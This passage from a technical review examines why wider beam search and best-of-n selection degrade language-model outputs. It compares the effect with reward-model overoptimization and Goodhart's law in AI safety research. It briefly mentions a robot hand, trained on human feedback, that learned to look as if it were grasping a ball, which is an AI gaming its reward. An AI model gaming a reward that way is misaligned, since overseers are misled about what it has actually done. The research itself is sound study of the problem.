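| CometKiwi, English–Chinese | 1 → 8 → 1,024 | XCOMET | 73.6 → 77.0 → 79.1 |
| CometKiwi, English–Japanese | 1 → 1,024 | Human raters | 44.7 → 67.4 |

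The comparison is rough because the candidates ranked by likelihood came from beam search, while the others were random samples. But likelihood also failed when Ott and colleagues drew up to 10,000 random samples and kept the most probable one. On this evidence, likelihood fails sooner and much more severely than a learned metric does for well-resourced languages. One likely reason is that an empty output or a copy of the source is available for every sentence, whereas a translation that exploits a weakness in CometKiwi must first appear among the samples.

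Across the six well-resourced language pairs, BLEU and chrF++ (a variant of chrF) peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly, while the learned metrics kept rising up to 1,024. Human ratings were higher with 1,024 candidates than with 1 for all five model sizes, which supports the learned metrics' indication that selection helps. However, the raters saw only 50 passages and only those two settings, so their ratings do not show where quality peaked. The baseline was also a single random sample, which is usually worse than the greedy output that Kovacs and colleagues used for comparison.

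There is less evidence on how pool size affects minimum Bayes risk decoding. Freitag and colleagues found that using BLEURT to select from 8 random samples beat beam search for English–German, and the score was still rising at 1,000 samples, but they also used BLEURT to evaluate the results. Soetedjo and colleagues kept 256 candidates and increased only the number of references, from 4 to 256, which improved scores on almost every metric, including those not used for selection. A larger pool of samples usually adds both references, which make each candidate's average score more reliable, and candidates, which increase the chance of selecting a mistake.

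Selecting from a large pool can go badly wrong, as it did in translation into Icelandic, for which the Qwen models had much less training data. As the number of candidates grew, chrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest, while all the learned metrics rose. Tan and colleagues tracked the output selected for a passage beginning "Oversight is not only for the benefit of incarcerated people" as the pool grew. With one candidate, the output was garbled Icelandic and had a CometKiwi score of 0.30. With 256 candidates, the selected output was partly in Chinese and scored 0.41. With 1,024, it was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80.

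## Beam search over reasoning steps in large language models

Large language models usually solve a mathematics problem by writing out a chain of steps before the answer. Beam search can choose among these steps much as it chooses among words in a translation. A wider beam can raise or lower accuracy, depending largely on what scores the steps.

### Scoring whole steps

A translation program can score every possible next token because the vocabulary is a fixed list. A reasoning step may be a whole paragraph, and nobody can list all possible paragraphs, so the program samples a few from the model. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested this version, with beam width k:

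1. Sample k possible next steps for each of the k partial solutions, which gives k² candidates.
2. Score every candidate.
3. Keep the k candidates with the highest scores.
4. Repeat until the solutions are complete or reach 24 steps.

At width 4, the program chooses among 16 candidates at each step. At width 1 it has only one candidate, so it writes a single random solution.

They compared two ways of scoring. One uses the model's perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is per token under the model. For a text of m tokens with log-likelihood s, perplexity is exp(−s/m), and lower values mean more confidence. A 100-token solution with a log-likelihood of −30 has a perplexity of about 1.35. Ranking by perplexity is equivalent to length normalization, which removes the advantage short solutions have under plain likelihood.

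The other scorer is a process reward model, a separate network trained to judge whether each step is correct. Paying people to label individual steps is expensive, so developers often have a language model finish the solution several times from a given step. If most attempts reach the right answer, the step was probably sound.

### How noise inflates the winning score

Dalal and colleagues assume that each candidate's score is its true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. One of the n candidates is correct, and its true quality exceeds that of each wrong candidate by the same amount, Δ.

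The correct candidate gets a single draw of noise, which averages zero. The highest-scoring wrong candidate has the luckiest of n − 1 draws, which inflates its score by roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)), or about σ√(2 log n) when n is large. The correct candidate scores higher on average only if

Δ > σ√(2 log(n − 1))

Solving for n gives the largest useful number of candidates:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

Since a beam of width k produces k² candidates, the widest useful beam is the square root of n̂, rounded down.

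| Δ/σ | Δ²/2σ² | Largest useful number of candidates | Widest useful beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2.33 | 2.71 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 91 | 9 |

The limit is very sensitive to the scorer's quality. Cutting the noise by 22% raises Δ/σ from 2.33 to 3 and the number of useful candidates from 16 to 91.

Dalal and colleagues describe the limit as conservative. Several candidates may be correct, and even a single correct one stays in a beam of width 4 unless at least four wrong ones outscore it. The square-root formula also overestimates the inflation in small pools. The largest of 15 normal draws averages 1.74σ, but the formula gives 2.33σ.

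### Perplexity against a process reward model

The experiment tested three language models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each beam width.

| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
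| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

With perplexity as the scorer, widening the beam from 1 to 4 made no real difference for Qwen but lowered Llama's score by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With the process reward model, the same change raised scores by between 3.4 and 8.9 points. The standard errors are as large as 3.7 points, so the size of any one change is uncertain. The contrast between the scorers is more convincing than any single gap because all three models did better with the reward model.

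The experiment is a weaker test of the formula. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred from the results that the widest useful beam was 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the reward model. They also tested no width above 4, because at width 4 each of the three repetitions took about a week per subject on one graphics processor. The experiment therefore never reached a width at which search with the reward model stopped helping.

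They also looked at individual decisions by Mistral on high school biology questions. In one case, the search ranked a path to the wrong answer (−3.041) above a path to the right one (−3.050). In 44.3% of 2,770 such decisions with perplexity scoring, the two best candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1. They suggest checking these gaps, or comparing beam widths 1 and 2 on a small sample, before using a wider search.

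In 25 cases where the single sample was right and the width-4 search was wrong, the wrong solution consistently had the higher score. This is weak evidence of a harmful bias, because a search that selects for high scores usually returns a higher-scoring solution than a random sample does, whether or not that solution is right.

### Random noise cannot explain the losses

The formula gives the point at which the best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the correct one, but searching past that point can still be better than not searching. Suppose that Δ/σ is 1, so the formula allows no search at all, and that 50% of the steps a model writes are correct. Under the same assumptions about noise, the higher-scoring of two steps is right 63% of the time, and the highest-scoring of four is right 74% of the time.

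If the noise in the scores is normally distributed and equally large for every candidate, a high score is always some evidence of quality, so choosing by score cannot do worse than choosing at random. Accuracy can fall below that of a single sample, as it did for Llama and Mistral, only if the scorer systematically favors certain bad steps.

In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) drew 64 solutions per problem from Llama-3.1-8B and found that perplexity did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones. It was also biased toward solutions that never reached an answer, which had unusually good (low) scores. Many of these solutions had repeated themselves, stopped early or rambled on. Repetition is easy to predict, so it lowers a text's perplexity.

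When Kang and colleagues used perplexity to choose among complete solutions, accuracy stopped improving or declined beyond 16 samples, even though they had first removed solutions without an answer. When they used another measure of confidence, which they call self-certainty, accuracy kept improving up to 64 samples. Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position are from being equal, while perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. The model's probabilities therefore contain useful information about correctness that perplexity does not capture.

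### Searching too hard against a reward model

A process reward model can also have systematic faults, and earlier work had found signs of them in larger searches. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested beam search on competition mathematics with a version of Google's PaLM 2. At budgets from 4 to 256 solutions per problem, they compared it with best-of-N, which samples N complete solutions and uses the reward model only to choose among them.

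Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up behind. The result depended on how often the model could solve a problem unaided. On the easier problems, beam search got worse as the budget increased, while best-of-N did not. On moderately hard problems, beam search stayed ahead, and on the hardest problems, neither method made much progress.

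Snell and colleagues suggest that the reward model already scores most steps of easy problems correctly, so searching harder mainly amplifies its errors. On hard problems, the language model rarely finds a correct solution, and guidance at each step helps more. Some solutions from the larger searches ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Short and repetitive outputs are also typical failures of searches for likely text, although this search maximized a different score.

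Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested beam widths up to 32 with two 7-billion-parameter models. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. On grade-school problems, search with a process reward model began more than 20 points ahead of independent sampling. It was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On harder competition problems, it ended nearly 30 points behind.

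Independent sampling has an advantage on coverage because it produces more varied solutions, but a user who needs one answer still has to choose among them. Another test by Yu and colleagues bears more directly on Dalal and colleagues' formula. They kept eight partial solutions at each step and increased only the number of candidates from which those eight were chosen. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. In a related search that used a network to predict the final outcome, 77% to 89% of failures involved a step where the program had usable partial solutions but kept none of them.

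Judging a step is harder when the answer is still far away. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, found that the correlation between the reward model's score and the correctness of the answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search uses these early scores to choose which partial solutions to keep, while best-of-N can score only complete solutions. Across 23 sets of mathematics problems, best-of-8 averaged 72.7% accuracy and beam search with width 4 averaged about 72%. The difference was not significant, but beam search generated many more tokens.

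### Beam search by probability in reasoning models

The best evidence on newer and larger models comes from a search that uses no reward model. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, studied eight open models, some of them trained to reason at length. Their beam search keeps "high probability partial hypotheses", so it scores candidates by the model's own probability, as in translation. The test questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

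For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply once the beam was wider than 2, a width at which most translation systems were still improving. Accuracy fell less steeply for models without special training in reasoning. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, it stayed flat or fell.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared beam search at width 8 with majority voting, which samples eight solutions and returns the most common final answer. Across seven models and four question sets, voting scored higher in 24 of the 28 comparisons, beam search scored higher in two, and two were ties. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.0% with beam search and 83.3% with voting, and Qwen3-235B scored 33.3% and 83.3%. Some smaller gaps mean little, because two of the AIME sets have only 15 questions each.

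Length bias does not seem to be the cause. Where the paper gives token counts for both methods, beam search produced solutions about as long as the sampled ones or longer, including about 60% longer for the conversational model DeepSeek-Chat.

### When more probable solutions are better

In other experiments, favoring probable text improved reasoning. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 50 answers per question from seven models and returned the one with the highest likelihood. They call this sharpening because it concentrates the model's choices on the outputs it already gives the highest probability. Choosing the likeliest answer beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task, and it beat greedy search in many cases, including at least one task for every model.

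Correct answers tended to have higher likelihoods than wrong ones. Easy questions could explain part of this, since a model answers them both confidently and correctly. Selecting among answers to the same question avoids this problem, so the improvement over random samples is stronger evidence that likelihood helps.

The gains usually leveled off after 10 or 20 samples, and accuracy sometimes fell after that. Huang and colleagues give two reasons. Some models were too weak at the task for their probabilities to be informative. In other cases, short answers that left out the reasoning had the highest likelihood, as with GPT-3.5 on grade-school mathematics. Dividing the likelihood by length generally gave larger gains.

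They also trained some models on the models' own most probable answers, without outside information about which answers were right. For the small model Phi-3.5-mini, this raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 19% relative to greedy search.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, favor probable solutions without looking for the most probable one. They sample each complete output x with a probability proportional to

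p(x)^α

where p is the model's probability and α controls the sharpening. With α = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and as α grows without limit it approaches the mode. They mostly used α = 4, which turns a twofold advantage in probability into a sixteenfold one.

Sharpening the probabilities of whole outputs differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. In the paper's example, the output "ab" has probability 0.40, and "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each. (These add up to 0.90, but only the ratios matter.) With α = 2, sharpening squares the probabilities. Squaring those of whole outputs makes "a" the more likely first token, with a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 against 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for "b". Squaring those of the first token alone makes "b" more likely, with 0.50² = 0.25 against 0.40² = 0.16 for "a". Sharpening whole outputs therefore favors a beginning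 that leads to one very probable solution over one that leads to several less probable ones.

No program can compute p(x)^α for every possible output, so Karan and Du approximate the sampling:

1. Write the next block of up to 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept or reject the new version according to how p(x)^α compares for the two versions, with a correction for how likely the program was to propose each one.
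4. After ten such attempts, go on to the next block.

Without that correction, a new version half as probable as the old one would replace it one time in 16 when α = 4. The program can therefore move to less probable text, which a search for the maximum would not do. The rewriting uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table shows their percentage accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column shows the same models' accuracy after reinforcement learning on similar problems.

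| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

Lowering the temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement. An α of 4 worked best. Karan and Du write that directly maximizing likelihood is not necessarily best for reasoning.

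Stock outputs are still a danger with sharpening. Suppose a model gives an empty answer a probability of 1 in 10,000 and divides the rest equally among a million good answers. Sharpening raises the empty answer's probability to about 1% with α = 2, 50% with α = 3, and 99% with α = 4. Karan and Du's program would still be unlikely to return it, because low-temperature rewriting would almost never propose it. If their models had such outputs, the method would rely on an incomplete search, as beam search does in translation. The method did not make solutions shorter. They averaged 679 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling.

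The benefits were smaller in later tests. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used the same method with α = 4 on newer Qwen models and a Llama model. On MATH500 it scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than sampling at a temperature of 0.6, a stronger baseline than the ordinary sampling Karan and Du used. On AIME problems it gave no consistent gain over ordinary decoding. The share of AIME solutions that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

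*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that sharpening helps only when a model is already fairly good at the task. With Phi-3.5-mini, a more accurate approximation of the sharpened distribution scored 43.6% on MATH500, while a rougher one scored 46.6%. Sharpened samples are also less varied, and *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that repeated samples can then give the same wrong answer.

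### Probable answers and probable texts

Likelihood can work better in reasoning than in translation partly because most of these problems have a single correct answer. A model can write the solution in thousands of ways, so each text has a tiny probability, but all the correct solutions end in the same number. If 60% of a model's solutions end in 12 and no other answer has more than 15%, 12 is by far the most probable answer, even if the most probable text is useless.

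Majority voting estimates the most probable answer directly. It is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding in which two solutions count as identical if their final answers match. In Kang and colleagues' test on competition mathematics, voting among 64 solutions scored 63.4%, against 56.7% for choosing the solution with the highest self-certainty and 48.0% for greedy search. Voting does not work for essays or most translations because few outputs are exactly the same.

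The experiments also differ in how far they search. Choosing among 50 samples and sharpened sampling are both unlikely to find a very rare bad output, as in Zenn and Geiping's tests. The gains from sharpening therefore suggest that likelihood is useful among the solutions a model normally writes, but they do not show that its most probable solution is correct.

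## How far this is a case of proxy overoptimization

The beam search curse has all the elements of proxy overoptimization. Developers want good translations, and the search procedure looks for likely ones, using likelihood as a proxy for quality. As the beam widens or the number of samples grows, likelihood keeps rising while quality peaks and then falls. Researchers have measured the same pattern with reward models, and comparing the two cases helps separate the general features of the curse from those that result from using likelihood as the score.

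### The likeliest of n samples

Widening a beam changes several things at once, including which partial translations the search keeps and, in some programs, when it stops. The sampling experiment by Ott and colleagues is easier to interpret because it varied only n, the number of random translations from which they kept the most probable. A larger n could never lower the likelihood of the chosen translation, but BLEU eventually fell. When they instead kept the sample with the highest BLEU score, its likelihood fell beyond 80 samples.

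A lower BLEU score could mean only that the more likely translations used different words from the reference. To allow for this, Ott and colleagues collected ten more human translations for each of 500 English–French test sentences. The table shows BLEU for the most probable candidate from each source.

| Candidates | One reference | Ten references |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 5 | 41.6 | 81.5 |
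| Beam search, width 200 | 33.5 | 65.8 |
| 200 random samples | 36.9 | 72.8 |

The wide beam scored about a fifth lower than the narrow one in both columns. Extra references raise every score, because a good translation has more texts to match. If the wide beam's translations had been good but unusually worded, the extra references should also have closed much of the gap.

The harm comes late because a small set of samples is unlikely to contain a particular bad output. An output with probability p appears at least once among n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The copied sentence in the earlier example had a probability of 0.008, so it appears in 8% of sets of 10 samples, 55% of sets of 100 and nearly all sets of 1,000. An empty output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in only 10% of sets of 1,000, but in 63% of sets of 10,000. When a bad output appears, the program chooses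 it if it is more probable than every good translation in the set. With few samples, the program mostly compares ordinary translations, and likelihood is a better guide to quality among those.

### The same curve in reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before quality suffers. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then used a proxy to improve a language model's answers and checked the results with the gold model.

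One way of improving the answers was best-of-n, which samples n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new system and the original model. This is the average, over the new system's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. For best-of-n it is

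KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of this number, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets the early gain, β sets the later loss, and the score peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses the formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Number of samples | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
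| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so each tenfold increase in samples adds at most 2.3 to it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it also predicted the results well for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so scores fell more slowly with them. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d). Its KL divergence had to be much larger before the answers improved, and also before they got worse.

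Keeping the likeliest of n translations is best-of-n with likelihood as the proxy, so the two experiments used the same procedure and had similar results. Neither paper draws this parallel. Ott and colleagues explain their curve by copies in the training data, without mentioning Goodhart's law, and Gao and colleagues mention beam search only as a variant of best-of-n for future study. Dalal and colleagues do make the connection, for reasoning problems. They describe best-of-n as beam search with a single step, and compare their own limit on the useful number of candidates to the point where Gao and colleagues' scores start to fall. They also trace the underlying effect, that the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, to 1993 research on reinforcement learning.

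It remains unclear whether the translation curve has the same mathematical shape, since nobody seems to have fitted the formula to it.

### When training ties likelihood to preferences

For some language models, likelihood and reward are nearly the same thing. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers without building a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the answer people preferred and lowers that of the other, relative to a reference copy of the model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the trained model's probabilities then contain an implicit reward for every token:

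reward of an answer = β log(new probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt

In this formula, β controls how close the model stays to the reference copy. A search for likely text under the new model is therefore also a search for text with a high reward.

Rafailov and colleagues report that a simple beam search improved on the model's ordinary answers, but when the beam became too wide, the answers won fewer comparisons and grew longer. They call this over-optimization. It is the closest link between a wider beam and overoptimization of a reward, although in translation wider beams make the output shorter. The answers probably grew longer because preference training had taught the model to associate length with quality, which can outweigh the usual advantage of short outputs.

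*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits direct alignment algorithms when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. The curve's error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Length corrections worked much better in translation, where a bias toward short outputs caused much of the damage.

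### Random error or a systematic fault

A proxy can fail because its errors are random or because it is wrong about particular kinds of output. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a measure can separate it from the goal:

- **Regressional:** the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for lucky noise.
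- **Extremal:** the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in the extreme ones that optimization reaches.
- **Causal:** someone intervenes in the process that connects the measure to the goal, and the connection breaks.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals takes advantage of the measure.

Causal and adversarial failures don't fit a translation search well. The search only selects among outputs, and no other agent is involved.

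Regressional failure alone cannot produce a downturn if the noise is well behaved. Suppose that the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues show that an output with proxy score s then has an expected quality of

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, quality rises by 1 point for every 2 points of proxy score, and it never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues did see their gold scores fall, so they attribute most of the decline to extremal failure. They suggest, for example, that a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so when answers are already far too long.

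The same test also suggests extremal failure in translation. Random errors would vary from sentence to sentence, but wide beams and exact search keep returning the same few kinds of bad output, such as empty strings and copies of the source sentence. Independent noise would also remain after someone fixed the output length or cleaned the training data. But exact search did as well as beam search when Stahlberg and Byrne held the output to the right length, and BLEU rose with beam width when Ott and colleagues trained on data without copies.

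There are also mild signs of regressional failure. In He and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence comparison, a small group of sentences accounted for most of the loss, while the rest were about as likely to improve as to get worse. Noise in the score can explain why a wider beam doesn't help most sentences, but only a systematic fault can explain the damage to the others.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failure into two kinds, and empty outputs seem to belong to one and copies to the other. In the first, model insufficiency, a relationship learned from ordinary cases is inaccurate elsewhere. Empty outputs fit this description when the training data contains none, because the model has to extrapolate their probability from other cases. In the second, a change of regime, the relationship itself differs between regions. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds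 the speed it was designed for. Copies are similar because most of the training pairs came from translators and a few from faulty web collection, and a high probability is a sign of quality only in the pairs from translators.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar decline in open-ended texts of equal length, so the systematic fault need not involve length or copied data.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, describes extremal failure as the result of optimizing so hard that the outputs are no longer typical. Translation is an unusually exact example because the model defines which outputs are typical. Random samples from the model are rarely empty, but in some systems exact search returns an empty translation for at least half the sentences.

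### Heavy-tailed error

Gao and colleagues' formula for random error depends on the noise being normally distributed or tightly bounded. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on an AI safety forum, examines what happens when extreme errors are more common. The post treats the proxy score as the sum of true quality V and an independent error X, and models optimization as accepting only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold.

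Suppose the threshold is 6 and that quality and error both have a standard normal distribution. An output with 3 points of each is then about 8,100 times as probable as one with 6 points of error and no quality, so high scores usually contain some of both. The post compares this with a distribution whose density is proportional to exp(−√|x|), which falls off much more slowly. For a total of 100 points, an output with all its points in either quality or error is then about 63 times as probable as one with an even split. Under this distribution, a very high score is almost entirely quality or almost entirely error. If error has the heavier tail, a very high score is nearly always due to error.

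*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) developed the post into formal results. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, raising the threshold eventually produces outputs no better on average than those produced without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising. A penalty on KL divergence doesn't remove the danger from heavy-tailed error, because a model can reach a very high average score by producing a few outputs with enormous errors while otherwise hardly changing.

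Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models. The scores looked approximately normal in most of their tests, which suggests light-tailed errors, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous.

These results cannot fully explain the curse. A log-likelihood can never exceed 0, so the threshold cannot rise forever. More importantly, according to the post, selection never does worse than choosing at random if error and quality are independent, but exact search does do worse. An empty translation conveys nothing, while a single random sample from Eikema and Aziz's German–English model scored about two thirds as high as beam search on METEOR. So in translation the error must depend on quality, with some of the worst outputs receiving some of the most inflated scores.

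Many readers of the post objected to the assumption of independence for similar reasons. One comment describes a case where the errors are unbiased and light-tailed but affect only mediocre outputs, while very good and very bad outputs have accurate scores. A very high score then nearly always belongs to a mediocre output with a large positive error. As the score rises, expected quality levels off at about 1 standard deviation above average (the comment suggests 0) instead of rising without limit.

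Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependent errors directly. They extend a distinction that El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, drew between a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, and a strong form, in which it is harmful. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors tend to occur where quality is low. If m is the score threshold, expected quality then shrinks roughly as

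(η/m)^(b − 1)

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and b = 3, expected quality is about 0.01 at a threshold of 10, compared with 1 without any selection. In this example, a lighter tail makes quality fall faster, the reverse of what the results for independent errors would suggest.

On long sentences, the curse looks like the strong form, because exact search nearly always returns a worthless output. When the length was fixed, a more thorough search neither helped nor harmed, which is closer to the weak form. The formulas come from invented distributions, and nobody appears to have measured how a translation model's errors are distributed.

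### Where the comparison breaks down

A reward model is trained to pick the better of two complete answers, whereas a translation model is trained to predict the next token, and its likelihoods can be accurate but still rank translations poorly by quality. Ott and colleagues tested whether the likelihoods were accurate by adding up the probabilities their English–French model gave to its 200 beam search outputs for each sentence. The total closely matched how often the human translation was among the 200. Likelihood was therefore a good estimate of how often a translator would write something, but it failed when the search used it to choose a single best translation.

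This affects what more data can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, KL)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. A developer should therefore let the KL divergence grow with log M. In best-of-n, KL is close to log n − 1, so the useful number of samples grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

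Translation has no comparable rule. Shaham and Levy's system learned from 36 million sentence pairs and still collapsed at wide beams, while Ott and colleagues avoided the decline by training on a small, clean dataset. Yoshida and colleagues showed that even a perfect model's most likely output can be bad. A reward model that perfectly matched human judgment would not have this problem, because its highest-scoring answer would be the one people judged best.

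The faults of likelihood as a score are also unusually easy to find. A reward model, by contrast, may give a high score to a string that the language model would practically never write. Kwa and colleagues used an automated attack to look for token sequences with high rewards, and the best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model, so random sampling would practically never produce it. When likelihood is the score, a bad output that outscores good ones is by definition more probable than they are, so it is easier to find.

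KL divergence is a poor measure of how far a search for likely text has gone. A program that always returns output y has a KL divergence of −log p(y) from the model. If the model gives the empty output a probability of 1 in 10,000, always returning it yields a divergence of 9.2. Always returning a translation with a log-probability of −11.5, the average for beam search in Freitag and colleagues' English–German system, yields 11.5. By this measure, the empty output departs less from the model, and a KL penalty would favor it. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare different methods of optimization.

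Translation search also differs from reinforcement learning because it does not update the model based on earlier results. It follows the same procedure for every sentence, whereas reinforcement learning can train a model to exploit a fault in the reward repeatedly. But best-of-n also leaves the language model unchanged, and it produced a similar decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

Finally, an empty translation is easy for a reader to notice or a program to detect. The wrong numbers and names that Amrhein and Sennrich found in translations selected with COMET are much harder to spot without reading the source. Gao and colleagues mention a more serious example, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The translation case is good evidence that strong optimization can go wrong, but we can learn little from it about how quickly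 people would notice a subtler failure.

### Whether weak search hid the fault

Beam search at ordinary widths produced good translations from models whose most probable outputs were often empty. Shaham and Levy write that small beams lessen this flaw, "perhaps unintentionally". Meister and colleagues suggest that the curse may be a blessing, since beam search produces coherent text from models that might otherwise produce none.

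The protection was only partly accidental. Nobody designed beam search to avoid empty outputs, but developers chose the beam width by testing several and keeping the one that gave the best translations. This stopped the optimization near the point where quality peaked, even if they didn't know why quality fell at larger widths. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early. In both cases, someone needs a measure of quality other than the proxy to know when to stop.

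Narrow beams only partly concealed the problem. Two papers reported it in 2016, one by Sountsov and Sarawagi and the other by Tu and colleagues, and anyone who tried a width of 100 could have seen it. The extent of the fault stayed hidden until 2019, when exact search showed how many of the most probable outputs were empty. A developer who looked only at translations from a width of 5 would have had little reason to suspect it.

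A narrow beam is a fragile safeguard. The best width differed widely between the language pairs that Koehn and Knowles tested, and results on medical text from He and colleagues suggest that a width tuned on news may not suit other material.

The protection depends on beam search discarding the end token at the first step. It doesn't come simply from limited computing power, since exact search can take less computation than a very wide beam. Yoshida's small change to the algorithm would remove the protection even at width 1, and an engineer who made a similar change to improve the search could remove it by accident.

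Some AI safety researchers would like to design systems that pursue an objective without pushing it to the limit, even when they could search perfectly. Jessica Taylor and colleagues called this mild optimization in 2016. Beam search is mild only in its results, because it always selects the highest-scoring candidate it has kept and would return the mode if it could find it.

Kwa and colleagues note that accepting any output above a score threshold could model an agent that chooses at random among acceptable actions. Suppose a translation program did this with likelihood, sampling from the model until an output passed the threshold. If the outputs above the threshold hold 10% of the model's probability, and the empty output is among them with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the program returns an empty translation once in 1,000 attempts. Exact search would return it every time if it were the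 most likely output. But if the developer raises the threshold until the remaining outputs hold 0.02% of the probability, half of the translations are empty. The method is safe only while the threshold stays modest, and the developer again needs an independent measure of quality to choose it.

Avoiding the texts with the highest likelihoods doesn't guarantee good writing either. Zhang and colleagues' program for open-ended writing discarded those texts and still did worse than simpler sampling methods.
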